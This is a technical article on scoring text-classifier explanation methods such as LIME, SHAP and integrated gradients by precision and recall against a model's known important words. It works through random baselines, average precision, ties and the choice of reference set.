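# Scoring explanation methods by precision and recall against a model's known important words

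## Models, explainers and the reference set

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. An explanation method, or explainer, gives each word in a text a score for how much it mattered to the classifier's output, and users usually look only at the few highest-scoring words. If we know which words the model used, we can measure the precision and recall of those top-scoring words. Precision is the share of the top-scoring words that the model used. Recall is the share of the words the model used that are among the top-scoring words.

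The answers matter wherever people act on explanations. Developers use explainers to check whether a classifier relies on accidental patterns in its training data. Lenders may have to use them because US law requires a creditor that refuses a loan to give the applicant its principal reasons. Those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

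### Two models that people can read

The simplest text classifiers treat a text as a bag of words. They record which words occur, or how often, and throw away the order. Take this sentence from a film review: "The plot is dull and the ending weak, but the acting is superb and often moving." It has 12 distinct words, and each of them is a feature, meaning one unit of input that an explainer scores. (For many neural networks the unit is a token, which may be only a piece of a word.)

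A logistic regression stores one weight for every word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words present, plus a constant, and converts the sum $z$ into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the constant is zero and a review contains "superb", with a weight of +2.1, "moving" (+0.9), "dull" (−1.4), "weak" (−0.8) and eight other words with weights of zero. The sum is 0.8, so the model gives a probability of 0.69 that the review is favourable. Without "superb", the sum falls to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21. The weights show which four words the model used and which eight it ignored, so no explainer is needed.

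A decision tree instead runs the text through a chain of yes-or-no tests, each checking whether one word occurs. For example, it might test for "superb", then for "dull" if "superb" occurs or "boring" if it does not, and continue until the branch ends in a class. The words tested along a text's path are the words the tree used for that text, though the text may not contain all of them.

Sparse logistic regressions and small trees are readable, meaning that their parameters show which features they use. Explainers exist mainly for models that are not readable in this sense, such as neural networks. A neural network turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and then mixes the embeddings through many layers. As a result, no single parameter holds the importance of "superb", and its effect can depend on every other word in the text.

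### How explainers score words

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which needs only the model's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text, each keeping a random subset of the words, and runs the classifier on every copy. The paper's sentiment experiments used 15,000 copies. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original text. To keep the explanation short, it allows only a fixed number of words into the linear model. A Lasso regression, which forces small coefficients to zero, picks the words, and a least-squares fit sets their coefficients, which are the scores. In the example, the classifier gives lower probabilities to copies without "superb", so "superb" gets a large positive coefficient.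 One weakness, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can be far from linear even close to the original text, and then no short linear fit describes it well.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. Start from an empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and record how far the output moves when a given word arrives. The Shapley value of the word is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ for the number of words, the value of word $i$ is

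$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The 12 words of the example have 4,096 subsets, and each further word doubles the number, so practical methods estimate the values from a sample. The best known are the SHAP methods from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). One of them, Kernel SHAP, is closely related to LIME. It runs a similar regression on damaged copies, but doesn't limit the number of words and weights the copies differently. LIME favours copies that keep most of the text, whereas Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to copies with one word left and copies with one word missing, and very little to those in between. With 12 words, a copy that keeps one word counts 252 times as much as a copy that keeps six.

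Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires a replacement value for each missing feature. The software can draw that value without regard to the remaining features (the interventional version) or draw one that tends to occur alongside them (the observational version). The two versions give different scores when features are correlated.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how fast the output changes as each number in the embedding changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all words, so this approach takes the least computation. Since each word's gradient is a list of numbers, it has to be reduced to one score, for instance by taking the length of the vector or the mean of its entries. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) count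 six variants in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which differ in how they reduce the list and in whether they differentiate the output probability or the raw score from which it is computed. A length is never negative, so the variants that use it cannot distinguish words that favour the predicted class from words that count against it.

Gradient times input takes the dot product of a word's gradient with the word's embedding. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) uses it for text as a quick simulation of deleting the word. The estimate is exact for the raw score of the logistic regression above, where the score of "superb" is its weight, 2.1, times 1 because the word is present. For a network, the estimate is approximate because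 it treats a nonlinear function as linear.

Gradient-based scores can fail badly where the function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give the variable a score of zero, even though it alone raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. The baseline represents the absence of information; for text, it is often embeddings of all zeros. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which matches the rise in the output.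 In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations instead of one.

These methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a review that four of them scored for the same neural network. The length of the gradient ranked "eastwood" highest of all the words, LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

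Some of this disagreement involves no mistake. Sarpong and Commey work through the function $x_1 x_2$, which can be pictured as a model that outputs 1 only when two particular words are both present. Integrated gradients gives each word one half when the baseline contains neither word, but gives the first word 0 and the second word 1 when the baseline already contains the first. Each result is correct for its baseline. So a disagreement between two explainers does not show which of them is wrong, or whether either is. Settling that requires a list of the words the model used, obtained without any explainer. This list is the reference set, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the gold set.

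### From scores to precision and recall

The top $k$ words are the first $k$ when the words are sorted by score. According to Shanklin and colleagues, taking the top $k$ is the most common way to turn scores into a selection of words. The ranking depends on how signs are treated. In the example, "dull" comes second if the words are sorted by the absolute size of their weights, but last if they are sorted by support for the favourable verdict.

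Suppose sorting is by size, and the reference set is "superb", "moving", "dull" and "weak". An explainer returns "superb", "dull", "acting", "moving" and "plot". Three of these five words are among the four in the reference set, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. "Acting" and "plot", which the model does not use, lower precision, and "weak", which the explainer left out, lowers recall. An explainer that returned all 12 words would have perfect recall but a precision of only 4/12, so neither number means much without the number of words returned.

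### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the example, "acting" and "plot" are errors because the model gave them no weight, even though most readers would accept them as reasons for liking or disliking a film. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

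A classifier can also rely on words that human readers would consider irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages, and LIME's explanation of one prediction featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have no sensible connection to atheism, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier very probably did use it. Scoring LIME against religious words marked by human readers would have penalised it for including such words, which were its most useful finding.

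Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also object to testing faithfulness by measuring whether explanations improve people's work. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the explanations reveal nothing about which words the model used.

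### What counts as the truth

The phrase "ground truth" also causes confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean the features that determine the label in the data, such as the words that make a review favourable, or the features that the model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and adopt the second meaning, which includes any spurious features the model uses. The reference set here is defined in the same way.

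An explainer can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other, as the two versions of the Shapley value show. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. The model had no access to body mass index, and the interventional Shapley value gave that feature a score of zero. The observational version gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model did use, which is a false alarm when measured against the model.

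In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes with both versions. The observational ranking contained more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list, so a biologist looking for genes to test would prefer it. The interventional version is more useful to a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused the loan, and Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainers resemble the applicant's. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) doesn't allow this choice, because it estimates importance without access to the model and so can only describe the data.

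### Why the reference set is usually missing

For most trained networks, nobody knows which words the model used. Nobody can read them directly from the parameters, and knowing the training data is not enough, because a network may have learned a shortcut that no one thought to look for. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that sentiment classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A person asked to mark the important words in such a review might well have marked the adjectives. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on image classifiers, even calls the true explanation ill-defined on real-world data, for much the same reason.

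Some evaluations do without a reference set and test the explanation by deleting words. If the returned words mattered, the predicted probability should drop when they are deleted (comprehensiveness) and stay about the same when only they remain (sufficiency). *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses both measures. Both are proxies, though, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Deletion also produces strange inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a model's score may fall merely because its training data contained nothing like them. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the explainer.

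Alternatively, researchers can set up the test so that they know the important words in advance. One way is to run the explainer on a readable model, as if its parameters were unknown, and compare the returned words with those the model demonstrably used. Ribeiro and colleagues measured LIME's recall this way on sparse logistic regressions and decision trees. Another way is to keep the neural network and change its training data. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into some of the training texts and set the labels of those texts to match, so that a network had to use the planted words to predict the labels well. Readable models give a more certain reference set, but they are much simpler than the networks people want explained. Planted words allow tests on those networks, though researchers must also confirm that the network learned to use them.

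## How precision and recall change with the number of words

Precision and recall share a numerator. If an explainer returns $k$ words, and $h$ of them are hits, meaning that they are among the $m$ words of the reference set, then

$$P = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad R = \frac{h}{m}.$$

If an explainer returns $k$ words and the model has $m$ known important words, then precision $P$ and recall $R$ satisfy $kP = mR$, because both sides equal the number of hits. Anyone who knows $k$ and $m$ can therefore calculate one score from the other. The two scores are equal when $k = m$. If there is at least one hit, precision is higher than recall when $k < m$ and lower when $k > m$.

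If two explainers return the same number of words for a text, the one with more hits has higher precision and higher recall. The two scores can move in opposite directions only when $k$ changes. A longer list keeps all the hits of the shorter one, so recall never falls as words are added. Precision falls with every added word outside the reference set and recovers somewhat with every added word inside it. The measures come from research on search engines, and Stanford NLP's textbook page *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes the plot of precision against recall as saw-toothed for this reason.

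Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, score explanations that select $k$ features on both precision and recall, since selecting every feature would give perfect recall. They also note that a small $k$ may miss important features, while a large $k$ may include unnecessary ones that obscure what the model did.

Both scores have ceilings that have nothing to do with the quality of the explainer. There can be no more hits than returned words, and no more than reference words, so

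$$P \le \min\left(1, \frac{m}{k}\right), \qquad R \le \min\left(1, \frac{k}{m}\right).$$

Stanford NLP gives the example of a query with 8 relevant documents, for which even a perfect search engine has a precision of only 0.4 over its first 20 results. Precision is limited in the same way when an explanation must return more words than the classifier used. Ribeiro and colleagues had LIME return ten words for classifiers that used at most ten words in any text. Recall, the measure they reported, could therefore always reach 1. But on a text where the classifier used four words, even a perfect ten-word explanation would have had a precision of 0.4.

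### Two explainers on one text

In this example, a text has $d = 20$ distinct words, and the model used $m = 4$ of them, the reference words. Explainer A ranks the four reference words 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 9th. Explainer B ranks them 2nd, 4th, 5th and 6th. The table shows the precision and recall of both explainers as the list gets longer, along with the highest possible values.

| $k$ | Precision, A | Precision, B | Precision ceiling | Recall, A | Recall, B | Recall ceiling |
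|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
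| 9 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A leads up to $k = 4$, where its precision is 0.75 against B's 0.50. They tie at $k = 5$. At $k = 6$ B leads by 0.67 to 0.50, and it stays ahead until A finds its last important word at rank 9. So a researcher who tests only at $k = 4$ will recommend A, and one who tests only at $k = 6$ will recommend B. One who tests only at $k = 10$ will find no difference, because both explainers have found all the important words by then.

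B's precision falls from 0.67 at six words to 0.40 at ten, but B made no avoidable mistake after rank 6. Its first six words already included every reference word, so the next four could not be reference words.

Setting $k = m$ for each text avoids the ceilings, so a perfect explainer scores 1 on every text. Search researchers call this R-precision, and Bastings and colleagues use it when they return as many tokens as they planted. But Stanford NLP notes that it is somewhat unclear why anyone should care about this point on the curve rather than the best point or the one that suits the application. Someone using an explainer on a neural network doesn't know $m$ and will look at five or ten words regardless.

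### What a random list would score

Suppose an explainer draws its $k$ words at random from the $d$ words of the text. Each reference word then has a probability of $k/d$ of being drawn, so the expected number of hits is $mk/d$. Dividing by $m$ and by $k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[P] = \frac{m}{d}.$$

When an explainer picks words at random, its recall depends on how much of the text it returns, and its precision depends on how much of the text the model used. In the example, random precision is 0.20 at every $k$, while random recall rises from 0.05 for one word to 0.50 for ten.

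Short texts inflate recall. If an explainer picks ten words at random from a 12-word text, its expected recall is 10/12, or 0.83. If the model used four of the 12 words, the random list contains all four 42% of the time. Even the worst possible list has a recall of 0.5, because only eight words lie outside the reference set and any list of ten must therefore include at least two of the four.

The effect differs a lot between datasets. Bastings and colleagues used one set of film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens and another of full reviews about ten times as long. If every token counts as a separate feature, ten tokens drawn at random would average a recall of about 0.5 on a typical sentence and about 0.05 on a typical full review. An explainer's recall of 0.6 with ten tokens would therefore be weak evidence in its favor on the sentences and strong evidence on the reviews.

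A single random list can score well above the expected value. With $d = 20$ and $m = k = 4$, a random list has 0.8 hits on average. The probability that it has three or more hits, as A does, is 65/4,845, or 1.3%. The probability that it has two or more, as B does, is 16%. So B's precision of 0.50 at $k = 4$ wouldn't be surprising from an explainer that chose words at random, even though it is two and a half times the random average. Averages over hundreds of texts vary much less by chance.

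### Summaries in one number

Papers often want a single score for each explainer. The most common choice for an unordered set of words is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Substituting $h/k$ and $h/m$ simplifies it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2h}{k+m}.$$

For a given text and a given $k$, F1 is also a multiple of the number of hits, so it ranks explainers exactly as precision and recall do. It adds information only when explainers return different numbers of words. This can happen in *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026), which counts a feature as returned if its score reaches a threshold, and compares methods mainly by F1. If a threshold let through A's first three words and B's first six, A would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75, B would have a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, and A would have the higher F1, 0.86 to 0.80. However, explainers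 score on different scales, so the same threshold can be lenient for one and strict for another. The comparison then partly measures how well the threshold suits each scale.

F1 also does not distinguish between missing words and wrong ones. A has an F1 of 0.67 with two words, both correct, because it misses half the reference set. It has the same F1 with five words, when it finds three of the four reference words but adds two wrong ones. F1 also has its own maximum, $2\min(k,m)/(k+m)$, which is 0.57 for ten words and a reference set of four.

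#### Average precision

Average precision uses the order of the words. It takes the precision at each rank where a reference word appears and averages these $m$ numbers:

$$AP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th reference word to appear. For A the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/3 and 4/9, which average to 0.86. For B they are 1/2, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, which average to 0.57. A wins by a wide margin because it put three reference words at the very top, and its late fourth word affects only one of the four terms. Yet B has found all four words by rank 6, when A is still missing one. A person who reads six words and needs to know everything the model used is better off with B, and the average precisions of 0.86 and 0.57 would point that person to A.

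Neither number should be read on a scale that starts at zero. The worst possible ranking places the $d - m$ other words first, so the reference words come last, and its average precision is still

$$AP_{\min} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{i+d-m},$$

as Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, show. That works out at 0.13 for the example.

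The random baseline is higher than one might think. Researchers usually assume that a random ranking has an expected average precision of $m/d$, the same as random precision. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, shows that this is only an approximation, and that it is far off when there are few items to rank. The exact value can be derived in two steps. Rank $r$ holds a reference word with probability $m/d$. When it does, the $r - 1$ words above it contain $(r-1)(m-1)/(d-1)$ other reference words on average. Adding one for the word itself, dividing by $r$ and summing over all ranks gives

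$$\mathbb{E}[AP] = \frac{1}{d}\left[H_d + \frac{(m-1)(d-H_d)}{d-1}\right], \qquad H_d = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1d.$$

With $d = 20$ and $m = 4$, this is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for $m/d$. It is higher because average precision only uses the ranks where a hit has just occurred, and precision is at a local high there. For a 12-word text with four reference words, the exact value is 0.46. Texts are short compared with the document collections these measures were designed for, so the correction matters more for explainers than for search engines. In the example, B's 0.57 is still above chance, but by less than it seems. Some researchers stop the calculation at rank $k$, and Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026) derived the expected value and variance under random ranking for that version too.

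#### Area under the curve

Stanford NLP treats average precision as an approximation of the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve consists of separate points, so the area depends on how software fills the gaps between them. Joining the points with straight lines gives A an area of 0.85 and B an area of 0.46. An older convention, interpolated precision, replaces the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one, then averages over 11 levels from 0 to 1. The justification is that almost anyone would look at a few more results if doing so raised the share of good ones. Under this convention, A still scores 0.85, but B rises to 0.67 because its precision is highest when recall reaches 1, so that value counts for every level.

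B gets 0.46, 0.57 or 0.67 depending on the convention, while A stays within 0.02 of 0.85. Areas or average precisions from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same formula.

#### Depth, and the whole order

Another summary is the depth, the number of words a reader has to go through to see every reference word. It is 9 for A and 6 for B. The best possible depth is $m$, here 4, and a random ranking needs $m(d+1)/(m+1)$ words on average, here 16.8. Bastings and colleagues report the average depth over texts as the "mean rank". Depth is the only one of these summaries that ranks B above A. Its weakness is that it depends only on the position of the last reference word. An explainer that ranks three reference words at the top and the fourth in 20th place has a depth of 20, which is worse than the depth of 19 for an explainer that ranks all four between 16th and 19th.

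Some benchmarks compare the entire order of the features with the true order, typically by a rank correlation. This counts the order among the important features, which precision and recall ignore, but also the order among features far down the list, which few users see. The two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, the newly proposed method had the highest rank correlation on every dataset. On the linear task, however, LIME had the highest top-$k$ precision, at 0.915, so a user who only wanted to know which few features mattered would have chosen LIME there.

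### The overlap of two lists

In a dense linear model every word has a non-zero weight and is in some sense used, so researchers compare the explainer's top $k$ words with the model's own top $k$ instead of a reference set of fixed size. Because both lists have the same length, precision, recall and F1 all equal $h/k$. They can reach 1 for any $k$, and the random baseline is $k/d$. But the reference set now grows with $k$, so a rise in the score from $k = 5$ to $k = 10$ may mean only that the list covers more of the text.

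Many papers report the overlap of the lists as a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either list. Two lists of $k$ words that share $h$ have $2k - h$ words between them, so

$$J = \frac{h}{2k-h} = \frac{P}{2-P}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

At $k = 4$, A shares three words with the reference set, so its Jaccard similarity is 3/5 and its precision is 0.75. B shares two, so its similarity is 2/6 and its precision is 0.50. Jaccard similarity is lower than precision for the same lists unless the lists are identical or share no words.

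The conversion works for single texts but not for averages. If the similarity is 1 on one text and 0 on another, the average similarity is 0.5, which would convert to a precision of 0.67, but the true average precision is 0.5. Because the formula is concave, converting the average similarity overestimates the average precision unless all texts have the same similarity, in which case the result is exact. The average precision is also never below the average Jaccard similarity, so it always lies between that average and its converted value.

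This lets us convert a published average Jaccard score into a range for the average precision. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested Anchors, which returns a small set of words sufficient to keep the prediction the same. Anchors determines how many words it returns, so for each text they used the same number of top words from a logistic model as the reference. The average Jaccard scores on three sets of reviews were 0.67, 0.29 and 0.22. The average precisions must therefore lie between 0.67 and 0.80, between 0.29 and 0.45, and between 0.22 and 0.36.

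### Averaging over texts

Published scores are nearly always averages over many texts that differ in both $m$ and $d$, so the rule that precision and recall agree at a given $k$ can fail.

Suppose explainers C and D each return five words per text for two texts, one with two reference words and one with eight. C has two hits on each text, while D has one on the first and four on the second. D has the higher average precision, at 0.50 to C's 0.40. But C has the higher average recall, because its recall is 1 on the first text and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.63, while D's is 0.5 on both. The two measures disagree because each hit counts equally in average precision, whereas a hit in a text with few reference words counts for more in average recall. Pooling all the texts before dividing would give a recall of 4/10 for C and 5/10 for D, so both measures would favor D, but texts with many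 reference words would then dominate the recall score.

Stanford NLP warns that precision at a fixed $k$ "does not average well" because it depends so much on the number of relevant items. The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve and the lowest possible average precision also depend on the share of items that are relevant. Boyd and colleagues calculate that the minimum area is 0.31 when half the items are relevant and about 0.03 when one in twenty is. They recommend subtracting the minimum from each area and dividing by one minus the minimum before averaging, so that the worst ranking always gets 0 and the best always gets 1.

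Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, rescale from the random baseline instead:

$$\frac{\text{area} - m/d}{1 - m/d}.$$

They needed a correction because in some of their artificial time series the informative stretch filled 20% of the series for one class and 40% for the other, so a random explainer would have scored about twice as high on the second class. Boyd and colleagues had considered this kind of rescaling and rejected it, partly because scores can become negative and partly because the lowest possible score still varies between datasets. I find neither objection decisive for explainers, because a negative score usefully shows that the explainer did worse than chance. The baseline does need care on short texts, though. For a series of 150 points with 30 informative ones, the exact expected average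 precision of a random ranking is 0.22, close enough to the 0.20 in the formula. For the 20-word text above, it is 0.31, and rescaling from 0.20 would make a random explainer look better than chance.

If a text has fewer than $k$ distinct words, the explainer returns all of them, so recall is always 1, and the denominator of precision should be the number of words returned rather than $k$. If a text contains none of the words the model uses, $m$ is zero and recall is undefined. Leaving such texts out is reasonable, but it changes the average precision by removing a zero for each of them.

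It also helps to compare explainers on the same texts. According to Stanford NLP, one search engine's average precision commonly ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries, and scores vary less between engines on the same query than between queries for the same engine. If explanations behave similarly, the difference between two explainers on each text is much steadier than either one's average.

### Ties

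All of these formulas assume that the explainer puts the words in a definite order, but often it doesn't. An explainer that limits the number of words, as LIME does, leaves the rest without a score, and explainers applied to small decision trees may give many words a score of exactly zero.

Suppose a third explainer, like A, ranks three reference words at the top, but gives the remaining 17 words, including the fourth reference word, a score of zero. Average precision is 1.00 if the software lists the fourth reference word first among the 17 tied words, and 0.80 if it lists that word last. Sorting routines commonly leave tied words in their original order, so the result could depend on where the word appears in the text. Breaking the tie at random gives 0.85 on average.

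Baer and colleagues use every distinct score as a threshold, so tied features enter the list together. In this example the list jumps from 3 words to 20, precision drops from 1 to 0.2, and recall rises from 0.75 to 1. The order of the text no longer affects the result, but the straight line between those two points gives an area of 0.90, more than random tie-breaking would give. Boyd and colleagues note that the correct path between two points on a precision-recall curve is generally not straight. Here precision would fall steeply as soon as the first few tied words entered the list.

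For a fixed $k$, if $t$ words are tied for the last $s$ places on the list and $u$ of them are reference words, the expected number of hits in those places is exactly $su/t$. With $k = 4$, the explainer above has three certain hits and an expected 1/17 of another, so its expected precision is 0.76.

### Signed and absolute scores

The order also depends on what the researcher does with negative scores. In the film-review example, the logistic regression counted "superb" and "moving" for a favourable verdict and "dull" and "weak" against it, and ignored the other eight words. Suppose an explainer recovers these weights perfectly. If the researcher sorts the words by absolute score, the top four are the reference set and average precision is 1. Sorting by support for the favourable class instead puts "superb" and "moving" first, then the eight ignored words, then "weak" and "dull". The same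 correct scores then give a precision at $k = 4$ of 0.50 and an average precision of 0.65.

The same mistake can happen in reverse. If the reference set contains only the two words that supported the prediction, the signed order has a precision of 1 at $k = 2$, and the absolute order, which puts "dull" second, has a precision of 0.50. The ranking has to follow the same convention as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues take the absolute value of a score as its importance, and LIME's documentation describes a list sorted by absolute weight. Bastings and colleagues reversed the rankings of some methods so that positive scores would mean support for the prediction. Gradient lengths have no sign, so a reference set of supporting words puts them at a disadvantage even if they find the words the model used.

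### Asking for five words, or cutting ten words to five

The scores from Shapley values and gradient methods don't depend on how many words the user wants to see, so a shorter list is always the beginning of a longer one, as assumed so far. This isn't true of LIME, because it uses the limit on the number of words, $K$, before it calculates the final scores.

The published method uses Lasso to select the $K$ words. As the Lasso penalty on large coefficients decreases, more words enter the model. *S-LIME* (2021) describes an algorithm that can trace the selected words across the whole range of penalties. A word may also drop out again as the penalty decreases further, so the ten-word selection may not include every word in the five-word selection.

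According to LIME's documentation, the software's default selection rule depends on how many words the user requests. For six or fewer, it uses forward selection, which adds one word at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. For seven or more, it fits a regression on all the words at once and takes those with the largest weights. The default is ten words, so requesting five words uses a different rule from cutting the default list to five.

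A constructed example shows how the results can differ. A linear model uses ten words of a long text, with weights of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, −1.2 and 1.0 for five of them and 0.7 for each of the others. When asked for ten words, LIME fits all the words in the text together. With enough copies, it recovers the weights almost exactly and ranks the word with weight −1.2 fourth.

When LIME is asked for five words, its regression makes each of them look more positive than it is. LIME creates each copy of the text by first drawing how many words to delete and then choosing which, as Lopardo and Garreau describe. Some copies therefore keep most of the text and others hardly any of it, so copies that keep one word tend to keep the others too. If all copies count equally, the correlation between the presence of any two words is about one third. A regression that includes only a few words therefore attributes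 to them part of the effect of the words it leaves out, and most of the omitted words here have positive weights.

Forward selection first picks the words with true weights of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. For the fourth place, the word with a true weight of −1.2 would receive a coefficient of only −0.45, while the word with 1.0 would receive 1.38, so the latter is chosen. For the fifth, the negative word would get −0.70 and a word with a true weight of 0.7 would get 0.93, so the negative word is passed over again. The five-word explanation therefore omits the model's fourth most important word. If the reference set is the model's five heaviest words, the shortened ten-word list has a precision of 1.0 and the five-word explanation has 0.8. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original text, which changes the numbers, but the selection still depends on which words have been left out.

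LIME can order the same leading words differently when asked for five words than when asked for ten. It refits the weights using only the selected words, so the coefficients absorb a different share of the omitted effects in each case. The two runs also use different random copies unless the user fixes the random seed. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) lists other ways to rank features with LIME, including by the product of coefficient and feature value and by the order in which features enter the Lasso path. These can produce different top words from the same copies.

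A table like the one for A and B can therefore be made in two ways for LIME. The first is to cut one long explanation to each length $k$. Each list then contains all the shorter ones, so recall never falls as $k$ grows. The second is to request a new explanation for every $k$. This tests the explanations that users would actually receive, but recall may fall between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, because the default selection rule changes there and a word found at $k = 6$ may be missing at $k = 7$. Users can also switch selection off, so that LIME scores every word and shorter lists are always the beginning of longer ones, but most users of the default settings never see such an explanation.

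## How a model's important words are defined

A linear model is readable in that anyone can look up its weights, but there are several reasonable ways to turn those weights into a reference set of important words. For the same model and text, two of these sets can have no words in common.

### A linear model and a review with five words

Suppose a logistic regression takes word counts as input and has an intercept of zero. A review contains five distinct words, some of them several times. Each word contributes its weight times its count to the model's sum. The contributions below add up to 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77 that the review is favourable. The last column shows how much deleting every occurrence of a word changes this probability.

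| Word | Weight | Count | Contribution | Change in probability after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.46 |
| boring | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | +0.17 |
| plot | −0.7 | 3 | −2.1 | +0.20 |
| the | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | −0.54 |
| actor | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.08 |

If importance means the size of the weight, the top two words are "excellent" and "boring". If it means the size of the contribution, they are "the" and "plot", because those words occur often. An explainer that ranks the words perfectly by one definition therefore has a precision and recall of zero at $k = 2$ when the other definition sets the reference words. Two words picked at random would average 0.4 on both measures.

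The word "the" added 2.4 to this model's sum, more than any other word did, so it counts as important even though a person would find it an implausible reason for liking a film.

A more cautious reference set would include every word with a nonzero weight. In this example that means all five words, so every ranking has a precision of 1 at every $k$ and the test is useless. The definition only works for sparse models, such as those in the LIME experiments. Even there, it treats a weight of 0.01 the same as a weight of 2.0. Few people would dispute the definition, though, because a word with zero weight contributes nothing and deleting it changes nothing. An explainer that returns such a word is wrong about the model by any of these standards.

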